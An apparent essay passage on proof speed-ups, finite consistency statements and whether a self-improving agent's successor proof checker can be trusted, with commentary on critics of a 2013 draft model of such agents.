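The theorems guarantee that some sentences have much shorter proofs in the stronger system, but an agent may never face a decision that depends on one of them. The budget example makes the payoff depend on Con_PA(2_6) by design.

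Friedman's results on sequences of trees show that sentences that are not about proofs can also have much shorter proofs in stronger theories. But these sentences are about enormous finite numbers, and it is hard to think of a practical decision that depends on them.

Finite consistency statements matter more to these agents than to ordinary mathematics. Whether a successor's proof checker could ever accept two contradictory results is a question about a finite consistency statement, but the relevant bound is the successor's budget, not 2_6. With a budget of 10^15 symbols, the saving from accepting Con_T is large but far smaller than the speed-ups in the general theorem, which can exceed any given computable function.

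A cautious agent could get the same saving by accepting Con_T(10^15) instead of Con_T. If T is consistent, T already proves this sentence, so accepting it adds no new theorems. The agent would need a new axiom for each larger budget, but it would not have to believe anything about proofs that no machine could produce.

In the discussion below the post about the 2013 draft, a critic objected that there are so many possible models of self-improving AI that work on any one of them is unlikely to prove relevant. Someone replied in defence of the draft that it was a first attempt, and that a precise model lets people say exactly what it cannot do. That is a fair defence of studying the model, but the budget example still does not predict what real systems will do. It applies to agents that act only on formal proofs, and an agent that acts on probabilities could take action a without any proof.
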